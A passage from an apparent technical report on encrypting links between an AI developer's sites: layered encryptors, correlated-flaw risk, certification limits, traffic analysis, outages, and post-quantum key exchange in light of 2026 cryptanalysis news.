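| MACsec | IPsec | Any IP network | More than 88 | More than 5.5% |

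In the last combination, the site also has to put the inner tunnel's Ethernet frames into IP packets before the outer encryptor can handle them. Optical encryption does not count as either of NSA's two layers, though an operator could add it underneath as a third.

A private AI developer can copy this architecture but not the oversight that comes with it. Government customers register each installation with NSA and renew the registration every year. A senior NSA official accepts the risk inherent in the design, and the customer is responsible for building it as specified. Each capability package also has a classified risk assessment. NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSFC) Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012), the first draft of the multi-site design, warned that anyone who used it outside government systems did so at their own risk.

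### The argument for a second layer

The case for nesting has three premises: any product may contain a serious flaw, an attacker has to defeat both layers, and the two layers' flaws are independent.

Any product may be flawed. RAND, for example, counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. NSA's *CSfC Components List* also requires manufacturers to sign an agreement to fix vulnerabilities promptly. NSA revises the list every two to three weeks and archives products it no longer approves, and customers have to migrate from those products.

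An attacker usually needs two working attacks, one for each encryptor. Someone who taps the black line can reach only the outer encryptor. The inner one has no address on the black network, so the attacker cannot send it even a malformed packet until the outer one is compromised. The operator then has a chance to detect the intruder on the gray network between the two encryptors.

Two encryptors in series don't stop every attack. An intruder on the red network doesn't need to defeat either layer. An inner encryptor that has been tampered with could leak the readable data it handles to someone on the black line by varying the size or timing of its packets, since the outer encryptor hides neither. The two layers also don't have to fail at the same time. If a flaw in the outer device let an eavesdropper decrypt recorded traffic, the eavesdropper could store the result and wait years for a similar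 flaw in the inner one.

The independence of the flaws is the weakest premise, and most of the benefit depends on it.

### How shared flaws change the odds

Suppose that each encryptor has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, meaning one that lets the attacker defeat it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both devices fail is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of the flaws are shared, perhaps because both devices contain the same code. Each device then has a 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw that is also in the other, and a 0.9% chance of one that is its own. The chance that both fail is

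0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

In general, if p is the chance of a fatal flaw in one device and β is the share of flaws that both have, the chance of losing both layers is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of flaws in common (β) | Chance that both layers fail | Improvement over one encryptor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 50 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 2 times |
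| All | 1% | None |

If the two encryptors share a tenth of their flaws, those shared flaws account for more than 90% of the remaining risk. A third encryptor with the same shared flaws would lower the risk only from 0.108% to 0.100%, so the money would be better spent on finding two products with less in common. Reducing the chance of a fatal flaw in each product to 0.5% would also cut the chance of losing both by about half.

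The 1% figure is only an illustration, and nobody has published a measured rate for network encryptors. It may also be much too low for an attacker as well funded as the one in the SL5 draft, who would search both products for flaws. If that attacker had a 30% chance of defeating either device, the chance of defeating both would be 9% if the devices were independent, and about 10% if they shared a tenth of their flaws. A second encryptor would still be worth having, but it would cut the risk to about a third of the risk with one device, compared with a hundredth for independent devices at 1%.

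### What two encryptors may have in common

Two encryptors from different companies usually run the same algorithms, and US policy encourages this. atsec, a company that tests security products, explains the rules in *What NIAP's Latest CAVP Mapping Means for CNSA Compliance*. A manufacturer that has its product evaluated in the United States can select only algorithms from an approved table, and may have to leave out AES-128 even where the requirements for that type of product allow it. A product evaluated abroad needs a mode that restricts it to NSA's set of algorithms before it can join the US list of compliant products. Both layers will therefore use AES-256, and a practical attack on AES would break both. They also use the same few public-key methods to agree on keys, so a large quantum computer could threaten both.

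Using AES in both layers is probably a reasonable risk. Cryptographers have studied AES for more than 25 years, and a less familiar cipher in the second layer could well be weaker. Mixing IPsec and MACsec adds some variety without weakening the cipher, since the two use different key-agreement protocols.

Encryptors from different manufacturers can still share bugs if they use the same software library. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* lists two modules from July 2026 for Juniper's network operating system, both built on OpenSSL. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, a copy of the US government's queue of products awaiting validation, includes CiscoSSL, which is Cisco's version of OpenSSL. A developer that bought one device from each company might therefore have the same bugs in both. In fast encryptors, dedicated circuits usually encrypt the packets, but software often handles certificates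 and key agreement, and a flaw in that software can be just as damaging.

Even separately written code can fail in the same places. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from one specification. They ran each version on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. IPsec and MACsec are long, intricate specifications, so two companies' engineers may well misread the same paragraph.

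A flaw that comes with a chip can also affect many products. In 2017 researchers found that a code library supplied with Infineon security chips generated weak keys, which affected national identity cards, login tokens and laptops from several makers. A buyer can seldom tell from a brochure which chip generates an encryptor's random numbers.

The operator can also create a shared weakness. If the same administrator sets up both layers from one workstation, anyone who bribes that person or infects that workstation defeats both layers, however different the devices are. NSA's separate management networks and certificate authorities guard against this, but a small team may find it hard to maintain two sets of administrators.

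The delivery route also matters. NSA lists production, updates, shipping and storage among the stages at which someone could tamper with a device, and requires a supply-chain assessment for each component. If one distributor keeps both encryptors in the same warehouse, someone could tamper with both in a single break-in. A buyer who orders from two brands might also receive the same product twice. For example, the queue that sec-certs copied lists a range of encryptors that Senetas makes and Thales distributes.

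### Two manufacturers, or one

Thiergart and colleagues require at least two inline network encryptors in series, from different suppliers, at every connection between facilities. They base this on what they call NSA's "Rule of Two". They count suppliers as different if different companies produce the devices, which would rule out using the same product under two brands. The requirement is meant to protect against flaws specific to one supplier's firmware, hardware, key management or protocol handling.

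NSA originally required customers to buy the two encryption layers from separate companies, according to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*. It now also accepts two products from one manufacturer if they are different enough. The manufacturer must document the similarities and differences in their cryptographic hardware, operating systems, cryptographic libraries and development teams. NSA also requires that the two code bases differ significantly and that the supply-chain risk be no greater than with two companies.

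Neither rule is stricter in every respect. NSA might approve two unrelated designs from one company, but the SL5 draft would reject them. Neither rule requires a comparison of the two products when they come from different manufacturers, so two companies that ship the same library could satisfy both. A developer could combine the rules by buying from two manufacturers and asking each for the information NSA requires when one manufacturer makes both encryptors. Manufacturers may be unwilling to give a private customer that much detail, and NSA has more leverage because it controls the approved list.

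### What the certificates cover

The SL5 draft also requires each encryptor to use a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for the hardware or software that stores keys and performs encryption. Secureframe's *FIPS 140-3* explains that NIST publishes the standard and runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Independent laboratories do the testing.

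The standard has four levels. At Level 1, the laboratory checks that the module implements approved algorithms correctly and manages its keys as the standard requires, but the module needs little physical protection. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. Level 3 also requires the module to identify each operator individually and to erase its unprotected keys if someone opens its cover. Level 4 requires the module to detect break-in attempts from any direction.

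Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore mainly makes a device harder to tamper with. This helps against a thief in a warehouse or a dishonest technician, but not against an attacker on the black line, who never physically touches the device, and it doesn't mean that the code has fewer bugs. The certificate may also cover only one component. Because the draft requires encryptors to "use" validated modules, a device with a Level 3 chip and badly written management software could comply. A certificate also applies only to particular versions, so an operator who installs an urgent fix may have to run an unvalidated version until the laboratory validates it.

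Buyers may have few Level 3 devices to choose from. Rajant (2025) announced that its inline security module had achieved Level 2, which is below the SL5 minimum. In mid-2026 the Senetas encryptors were still waiting for FIPS 140-3 validation. Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a historical list in September 2026, according to Secureframe. A developer that needs two unrelated products, both at Level 3 and both fast enough for a 400 Gbit/s link, should start looking early.

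NSA's scheme relies on a Common Criteria evaluation, which covers more of the device. Common Criteria is an international system in which a laboratory checks a product against a Protection Profile, a published list of requirements and tests for that type of product. For the two kinds of device in NSA's design, the requirements include Common Criteria's *PP-Module for VPN Gateways* and *PP-Module for MACsec Ethernet Encryption*. The laboratory examines, among other things, how the device logs events, identifies its administrators and sets up its encrypted tunnels.

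However, the MACsec document excludes from evaluation any function that is irrelevant to its requirements, even though an attacker can still use it. An encryptor with a flaw in an unlisted diagnostic service can therefore pass the evaluation and remain vulnerable. NSA also limits US evaluations to 180 days, and some take less than 90, whereas the attacker in the SL5 draft works for years.

NSA itself certifies Type 1 equipment for classified information, and most of its criteria are not public. NSA says that its Protection Profiles do not draw on the Information Assurance Security Requirements Directive, its internal requirements for government equipment, so passing a Common Criteria evaluation is no evidence that a product would meet those requirements.

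| | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria | NSA Type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | The module that stores keys and encrypts | The security functions listed for that type of device | The device, for use with classified data |
| Who judges | Laboratories, then NIST and the Canadian centre | Laboratories, then a national authority | NSA |
| Main gaps | Software outside the module; unknown flaws | Unlisted functions; unknown flaws | Outsiders cannot check what NSA tested |
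| Who can buy | Anyone, subject to export rules | Anyone, subject to export rules | Government and its contractors |

None of the three can show that an operator has configured a device properly or kept intruders off the red network.

Thiergart and colleagues rate Type 1 as a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and suggest that it may be preferable if the government cooperates. An AI developer without a government contract cannot simply order Type 1 equipment. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against their attacker or Type 1 is necessary. This question is hard to answer from outside government because the Type 1 criteria are largely secret and a FIPS level does not measure resistance to an attacker with a given budget. They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand their attacker, even with several validated encryptors in series, and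 have asked for evidence either way.

Speed is another obstacle to using Type 1 encryptors. The example's link would need 40 KG-245X encryptors at each site, in addition to the other layer. Two MACsec devices from different manufacturers would be far more practical at 400 Gbit/s, but they would have more in common with each other.

### Delay, failures and upkeep

The smallest drawback of the second layer is delay. It adds a device at each site and roughly doubles the encryption delay, which is still tiny compared with the time light takes to travel between the sites. After a complete restart, the inner encryptors cannot negotiate until the outer tunnel is working, so with IPsec in both layers, the two negotiations take at least 32 milliseconds instead of 16.

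The bandwidth loss is also modest if packets are large. Copying the 2 TB model through two IPsec tunnels takes about 43 seconds in 1,500-byte packets and 40.5 seconds in 9,000-byte packets, compared with 40 seconds without encryption.

Adding a second encryptor in series makes outages more likely, because the link works only when every device does. If each encryptor is available 99.99% of the time and they fail independently, a link with one at each end is down for about 1.8 hours a year. With two at each end, it is down for about 3.5 hours. In theory, a second path with four more encryptors would nearly eliminate this downtime, but the spares have to be different enough that a faulty update doesn't stop both paths together. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to arrange spares for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail. During a long outage, staff may be tempted to connect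 a cable around the broken device, which would restore the link with only one layer of encryption.

With two layers, staff also have to renew two sets of certificates, run two management systems and test two manufacturers' updates together. General Dynamics Mission Systems, which sells Type 1 encryptors, says layered commercial equipment is cheap per device but more expensive over its lifetime. NSA, which promotes the commercial route, expects competition to save money. Both have an interest in their own answer. Which option costs less will depend on how many links a developer runs and whether it already has staff who know both products.

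The extra work can also reduce security. In its explanation of the diversity rule, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft, NIST warns that added complexity could lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. In the example where the two encryptors share a tenth of their flaws, the second encryptor lowers the chance of a fatal failure by about 0.9 percentage points. If running two systems raised the chance of administrators letting readable data out past both devices by the same amount, the second encryptor would bring no benefit.

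## What an encrypted link leaves exposed

Two flawless encryptors in series keep an eavesdropper from reading or altering the traffic between two sites. They don't stop an intruder who is inside one of the sites, or keep the link running if someone cuts the cable. Unless the operator adds padding, an eavesdropper can also see when the sites communicate and how much they send. Someone who records the traffic may be able to decrypt it years later if the mathematics behind the keys is broken.

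### An intruder at one end

An encryptor encrypts whatever reaches its red port, whether it comes from a researcher or an intruder. If an intruder takes over a computer at site A, that computer's packets arrive at site B with valid authentication tags, and B's encryptor delivers them like any others. Encryption can also help the intruder a little, because anyone monitoring the long-distance line for attacks sees only encrypted data.

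The link therefore exposes each site to the other's risk of a break-in. Suppose that each site has a 5% chance of an undetected break-in each year, and that an intruder at any site can reach everything at the sites linked to it. The yearly chance of a break-in that affects every linked site is then 9.75% with two sites and 18.5% with four. In practice the sites won't be equally safe. An office in a city, with hundreds of staff and visitors, is easier to enter than a guarded data centre, and the link exposes the data centre to that higher risk.

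Someone at site A who gained access to weights stored at site B could also use a fast link to copy all 2 TB in 40 seconds. They would still have to get the copy out of site A, but carrying a disk out of A may be easier than carrying one out of B.

The operator can limit the damage by letting only certain computers communicate across the link. The encryptors can enforce this, but their rules cover only addresses and types of traffic, so an intruder who controls a permitted computer still gets through. Computers at site B therefore have to check who is making each request. The operator could also add a guard, a device that checks the content of each message against rules, but it would slow the traffic considerably.

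Thiergart and colleagues put the systems that can read protected weights into weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network, and prohibit direct network connections between them, so an intruder in one enclave has no direct path to another. They also require every facility on the network, including remote offices, to meet the whole standard. An office in San Francisco would have to follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Staff could not bring wireless devices into those rooms or hold video calls there.

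### Attacks on the device itself

Attackers also target the device at the network boundary, because it faces the outside line and handles all the traffic. SANS (2025), a security training organisation, described two flaws in Cisco's ASA and Firepower devices, firewalls that many organisations also use as VPN gateways. The worse flaw, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, let attackers run their own code on the device. Attackers had been exploiting both flaws since May 2025. In November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that federal agencies had reported devices as patched when they had installed a version still vulnerable to attack.

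Attackers were also exploiting a flaw with a score of 9.8 in Fireware, the operating system of WatchGuard's firewalls. This flaw is more relevant to encryptors because it was in the program that negotiates keys using IKE. An IPsec encryptor has to run a similar program on its black side, where outsiders can send it messages. The Cisco devices run a web server for remote users, which an inline encryptor doesn't need.

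An encryptor on a leased optical path is harder to reach than a gateway on the internet, because an attacker has to splice the cable or break into the carrier's equipment before sending the encryptor anything. This keeps out most criminals, but the adversary described in the SL5 draft could do either, so a second encryptor from another manufacturer is still useful.

Operators also have to install fixes quickly and check which version each device is running. CISA told agencies to update every affected device, including those that did not face the internet. On a link with four encryptors, each fix requires a short outage or a switch to a spare path, plus a test that the devices still work together.

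### What volume and timing reveal

Suppose the two sites are training one model together and exchange 2 TB of updates every hour. Someone who taps the line sees a burst of about 40 seconds at full speed each hour and can work out how much data it carries. If each parameter takes one or two bytes, the model probably has one or two trillion parameters. A missing burst suggests a breakdown. When the bursts stop for good, the run is probably over and a new model may be on the way.

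A thief could not run the model with the information an encrypted link leaves exposed. Some of that information is also available elsewhere, since anyone who knows a data centre's power supply can roughly estimate its computing capacity. But a saboteur could use it to choose when cutting the cable would do the most damage.

Packet sizes can reveal more when an observer can tell individual messages apart. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues studied chatbots that sent each fragment of a word in its own encrypted packet. Using only the packets' sizes, they reconstructed 29% of the replies and inferred the topic of 55%. An encryptor between two sites makes this harder because it mixes everyone's traffic into one stream between the same two addresses, although the traffic of a researcher working alone at night might still be distinguishable.

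Someone who has tampered with an inner encryptor can also use packet timing to send data out. If the device sent one bit per thousand packets by slightly delaying some of them, it would leak 31,000 bits a second over the 400 Gbit/s link. At that rate, sending the 2 TB model would take 16 years, but sending a page of notes on a new training method would take less than a second.

Padding traffic to a constant rate remedies all of these leaks. The outer encryptor sends packets of equal size at equal intervals and fills the gaps with dummy data, so the line looks the same whatever the computers are doing. In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a standard method for IPsec, and IEEE published one for MACsec. The IPsec method can pack several small packets into one large one or split a packet across two, so a 64-byte packet doesn't take up 1,500 bytes of capacity.

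The operator has to choose the rate. At a high rate, most of the traffic is filler, and at a low rate, real data has to wait. If the sites really exchange 2 TB an hour, or 48 TB a day in each direction, and encryption overhead is ignored, the choice looks like this:

| Constant rate | Time to send 2 TB | Total sent per day | Share that is filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 4,320 TB | 98.9% |
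| 40 Gbit/s | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 432 TB | 88.9% |
| 5 Gbit/s | 53 minutes | 54 TB | 11.1% |

On a leased wavelength, the developer has already paid for the full capacity, so the filler costs little more than electricity. Optical encryption sends a constant stream anyway. On a shared network where the carrier charges by volume, 4,320 TB a day could be very expensive. The slow rates save bandwidth but may leave expensive processors waiting for data. The operator has to keep the chosen rate constant, because raising it before every large training run would reveal the run to anyone monitoring the link.

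### When the link goes down

Anyone who can reach the cable can cut it, and a jammer can block a wireless link. An attacker can also stop the traffic without visible damage by altering one bit of every packet, since the encryptor at the other end drops any packet that fails its integrity check. In this respect, encryption makes a link more fragile, because an unencrypted link would carry most of the damaged data to its destination.

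A link can also stop without an attack. If staff forget to renew a certificate before it expires, the encryptors can't authenticate each other the next time they negotiate. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people, including O2's customers in Britain, for most of a day. A link with two encryptors at each end has at least four certificates to renew, plus those of the authorities that issued them.

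When an encryptor breaks, it can fail closed, which blocks all traffic, or fail open, which lets traffic through unencrypted. Some network equipment is designed to fail open, with a relay that connects its two ports when the power goes out, because its owners consider staying connected more important than the security check. A link that carries model weights should fail closed. If a faulty update made the encryptors at both ends fail open, the sites would go on communicating normally, and an eavesdropper could copy the whole model in 40 seconds, before anyone could respond to an alarm.

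If only A's encryptor failed open, B's would reject the unencrypted packets. Most programs would soon stop sending because they received no confirmation. By then, a 400 Gbit/s link could already have carried about 400 MB during the 8-millisecond round trip. That is only 0.02% of the weights, but it could be a lot of source code.

Because any fault in a fail-closed device stops the traffic, a developer that depends on the link needs a spare path. The two cables should follow separate routes along their whole length. This can be hard to confirm, since two carriers may rent fibre in the same duct. A spare encryptor must also negotiate its own keys, because reusing the broken one's keys could repeat its nonces. The negotiation takes a few hundredths of a second, usually less time than detecting the fault.

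Thiergart and colleagues leave redundancy for fail-closed encryptors as an open question. It is difficult because a single cause, such as a faulty update or an expired certificate, can take down both paths. If two paths that are each down for about 3.5 hours a year failed independently, both would be down together for only about 5 seconds a year. But if a tenth of the downtime came from shared causes, both would be down together for about 21 minutes a year, nearly all of it due to those causes.

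To avoid shared faults, the second path would need different products from the first. Each path already uses two manufacturers, so the developer would need four, and few sell suitable encryptors at this speed. A cheaper option is to buy the same products for both paths but update them a week or more apart. However, this gives an attacker who knows about a flaw that much longer to use it on the devices updated later. If the sites can work separately for a day, the developer may do better to accept some outages.

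### Recording traffic to decrypt later

An eavesdropper who can't read the traffic can still store it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, NSA warns that attackers already do this, hoping quantum computers will one day break the encryption. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later".

A state can afford to store the encrypted traffic it intercepts. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, storing the 48 TB of data that site A sends each day would cost about $1,000. Padding the link to its full 400 Gbit/s raises this to about $86,000 a day, or $32 million a year, because the eavesdropper can't tell filler from data and has to keep it all. The adversary in the SL5 draft has a budget of up to $1 billion and could still pay for that.

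A large quantum computer could break the ordinary key exchange that the eavesdropper recorded along with the traffic. Ordinary key exchange relies on mathematical problems that such a computer could solve, and the solution would yield the AES keys. Forward secrecy doesn't help, because the attacker computes the secret from the recorded messages without stealing anything. AES-256 itself is much less vulnerable. The best known general method of quantum search would still need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to find the right key among 2²⁵⁶, which is out of reach.

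Whether this matters depends on how long the data has to stay secret. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the question to an inequality. If x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years until the new key exchange is in place, and z the number of years until someone can break the old one, then the owner has a problem when

x + y > z

Model weights lose value fairly quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that pace, a rival could match a model after five years with less than 1% of the original computing power. Five years is therefore a reasonable value for x if the concern is commercial theft. It may be too short for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since that ability doesn't fade when better models appear. The link also carries data about staff and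 the site's own defences, which may stay sensitive for longer.

If the developer needs two years to replace its encryptors, the last traffic sent through the old ones, at the end of 2028, has to stay secret until the end of 2033. Nobody knows z. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) notes that 15 was still the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating. But it also predicts that, even on conservative estimates, quantum computers will break today's cryptography less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring. A developer that waits for them to beat ordinary computers before replacing its encryptors may not finish in time, and the new encryptors would not protect traffic that someone has already recorded.

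Signatures are less urgent in one respect, because an attacker who learns to forge them in 2035 cannot go back and impersonate site B in 2027. However, some devices have signature keys built into their hardware to verify that updates come from the manufacturer. An attacker who could forge those signatures during a device's lifetime could install their own software on it.

### ML-KEM

The replacement for ordinary key exchange is ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024. It relies on a problem that would be easy without some deliberately added errors. Take a large table of public numbers M and a secret list of small numbers s, and multiply them. Anyone who knows M and the result can find s by solving simultaneous equations, as in school algebra. But if small random errors e are added, so that

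t = M·s + e

then nobody knows an efficient way to recover s from M and t.

A's encryptor generates s and e, keeps them secret, and sends M and t to B (in practice it sends a short seed from which B can generate M). B's encryptor wants to return a random secret m, made up of 256 bits. It picks a list of small numbers r and small errors f and g, and sends back

u = Mᵀ·r + f and v = t·r + g + m·(q/2)

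Here Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped, and q is 3,329. All the arithmetic wraps around at q, as a clock does at 12. A's encryptor then computes

v − s·u = m·(q/2) + (e·r + g − s·f)

The large terms cancel, and everything in the last brackets is small. For each bit of m, the result is close to zero if the bit is 0 and close to 1,665 if it is 1, so A can round the errors away. Both devices now have the same 256 secret bits, from which they derive the traffic keys. An eavesdropper who has M, t, u and v but not s cannot separate m from the rest.

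Mathematicians describe this as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In ML-KEM-1024, the largest version, M has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or more than a million entries, but they follow a pattern, so 4,096 numbers determine them all. This pattern makes ML-KEM a structured lattice system, while unstructured systems use tables without one. The pattern saves time and space but may give attackers something to exploit.

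ML-KEM is already in wide use. In October 2025, most of the web traffic that people sent through Cloudflare had post-quantum encryption. For IPsec, a draft IETF profile specifies how to add ML-KEM to the usual negotiation. The encryptors begin with an ordinary exchange, using a 384-bit elliptic curve or arithmetic modulo a large prime, and then perform an ML-KEM-1024 exchange under its protection. The ordinary exchange comes first because an ML-KEM-1024 message is at least 1,568 bytes long, too big for a 1,500-byte packet, and IKE can split long messages safely only after the devices share a key. The extra exchange adds one round trip, so a negotiation between sites 800 km apart takes at least 24 milliseconds instead of 16.

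### The American algorithms and deadlines

CNSA 2.0, the second version of the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite, is NSA's list of approved algorithms for the transition. Stern (2026) presented the list at a conference in March. An encryptor would use almost all the algorithms on it.

| Algorithm | Job in an encryptor |
|---|---|
| AES-256 | Encrypting the traffic |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Agreeing on keys |
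| ML-DSA-87 | Signing certificates and key exchanges |
| SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Producing the short digests that signatures cover |
| LMS or XMSS | Signing the device's internal software |
| SHA3-384 or SHA3-512 | Checks inside the hardware, such as at start-up |

ML-DSA is also based on structured lattices. LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly, so a better attack on lattices would not affect them. They suit software updates because a manufacturer signs those only occasionally.

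New commercial equipment for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 agencies must phase out older systems that cannot run them. For their most important systems, civilian agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch key exchange and the end of 2031 to switch signatures, with the rest to follow by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain recommends completing the most urgent changes by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

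These dates don't bind a private AI developer, but they affect what it can buy, because encryptor manufacturers sell to governments. They also suggest that the developer in the example, whose traffic has to stay secret until 2033, should not use ordinary key exchange alone on a new link. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that NSA has warned buyers they may be unable to update a device's firmware signatures and built-in keys later. A developer that buys the wrong encryptor now might therefore have to replace it.

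### Preshared keys

A simpler protection against quantum computers has been available for years. IETF's *Mixing Preshared Keys in the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)* describes how two devices can mix a secret they already share into the keys they negotiate. Staff load the same long random number into both encryptors. An eavesdropper with a quantum computer could break the recorded key exchange but would still lack the number needed to derive the traffic keys.

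This is safer than using a preplaced key on its own, because the encryptors still negotiate fresh keys each time. Someone who later steals the preshared key would still have to break the key exchange to read anything. However, the preshared key protects the traffic but not the first negotiation messages, so an attacker with a quantum computer could learn the devices' identities.

The drawback of preshared keys is that a trusted person has to carry them between sites. One trip is enough for two sites, but if each pair of sites has its own key, 20 sites need 190 keys, and every replacement means more travel. IETF's *ML-KEM IKEv2* (2024) therefore treats preshared keys as a temporary option.

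MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Orders Rapid Shift to Post-Quantum Crypto* describes a November 2025 memo that tells the US military to phase out, by the end of 2030, the use of preshared keys as protection against quantum computers. The memo also bars new purchases of products that rely on them for this purpose, with an exemption for systems that distributed keys this way before 2010. The policy makes sense for an organisation with a vast number of devices, but a developer with two or three sites can manage a few keys by hand. Such a developer would do well to use a preshared key together with ML-KEM, because the preshared key adds protection that doesn't depend on public-key mathematics.

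### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems related to those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with problem size than it would with an exponential method.

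This is less serious for today's encryptors than it sounds, because a method that is faster on enormous problems can be much slower on smaller ones. In an invented example, the old attack is exponential and takes 2^(0.3n) steps on a problem of size n, while the new one is quasi-polynomial and takes 2^((log₂ n)³). The new attack is far faster at n = 16,384, where it takes 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps against 2⁴⁹¹⁵, but far slower at n = 1,024, where it takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ against 2³⁰⁷.

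The real algorithm has the same weakness. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes in NIST's standards the algorithm would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a panel member at IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He is not neutral, because IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards, but Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its own attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no real threat to either standard.

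According to the announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the results lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Some cryptographers already distrusted the structure. A June 2026 essay on the cr.yp.to blog argued that attacks had damaged ideal lattices, a more tightly structured type, so badly that no expert would now recommend them as a foundation. ML-KEM uses module lattices, which have less structure, so that damage doesn't automatically carry over.

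The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and choosing the highest security level each application can support. It also encouraged combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. NIST reviewed the research and reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST also plans to retire the older algorithms sooner but has not yet set new dates.

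The panel's advice is easier to apply to network encryptors than to most equipment. FrodoKEM, an unstructured lattice scheme, needs keys of about 21,500 bytes at its highest level, roughly 14 times the size of ML-KEM-1024's. Keys that large could slow down a website that serves millions of short visits, but they would have no noticeable effect on two encryptors that negotiate once an hour over a 400 Gbit/s link. The main obstacle is finding products that support both schemes and have passed the validations that the SL5 draft requires.

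### Factoring, AES and the unpublished discoveries

Other cryptanalytic results of 2026 concern older algorithms. In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. RSA is a public-key system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. The previous record was 862 bits, set 16 days earlier with another AI agent. Before that, the record had been 829 bits since 2020. Weis said many organisations with large numbers of data-centre processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

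This affects an encryptor only if its certificates still use such short keys. By the standard estimate for the best factoring method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and a 3,072-bit number about 10¹⁷ times as much. NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as an interim minimum, according to TecnoAndroid's *NSA, sei passi per accelerare la crittografia post quantistica*. The September records relied on faster use of a known method, which does not make it practical to factor keys of that length.

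Anthropic also reported in July that Claude found a better attack on a reduced version of AES. The attack doesn't break the full cipher, so operators don't need to change anything.

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, NSA issued a warning that may matter much more. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". These are separate from the published lattice work, and thezvi attributes them to both OpenAI and Anthropic. NSA called the danger "a significant threat", while a joint statement from NSA and two other US bodies on the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggested that the statements address different questions. Well-implemented encryption may protect traffic today, but someone who records that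 traffic may be able to decrypt it later.

The details of the discoveries are still secret. Gongora's *Digital security* recounts that when Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said AI companies had briefed him, was asked what the discoveries affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." Two days after the NSA warning, Google and Mozilla said they were moving away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* notes that NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, and quotes a cryptographer who saw no sign that the browser makers believed a practical break existed. Britain's NCSC responded on 3 December, urging organisations to keep to its existing timetable, with the most urgent work complete by 1 January 2031.

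If Prince is right, the discoveries affect the key exchange and certificates of most encryptors now in service. An operator can ask the manufacturer for an update that adds ML-KEM. NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that cannot be upgraded, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. ML-KEM would protect the traffic from eavesdroppers who record it, but not from someone who can forge an encryptor's signature and pose as the other site. That attack would not require recording traffic or waiting, so certificates may need replacing sooner than the official deadlines imply. In the meantime, a preshared key would stop the impostor, because the encryptors also use it to authenticate each other.

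## Training one model across several sites

Training traffic is probably the heaviest load a developer could put on an encrypted link. It is also the most sensitive, because it is nearly equivalent to the model itself. The amount that must cross the link can vary several hundredfold depending on the training method.

### Why developers spread out a training run

Companies train one model across several sites mainly because of limits on electricity. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building the company's second large AI data centre so far from the first. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, a report from a November 2026 supercomputing conference, adds cooling and floor space. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) also mentions permits, as well as rules that keep some valuable training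 data in one place.

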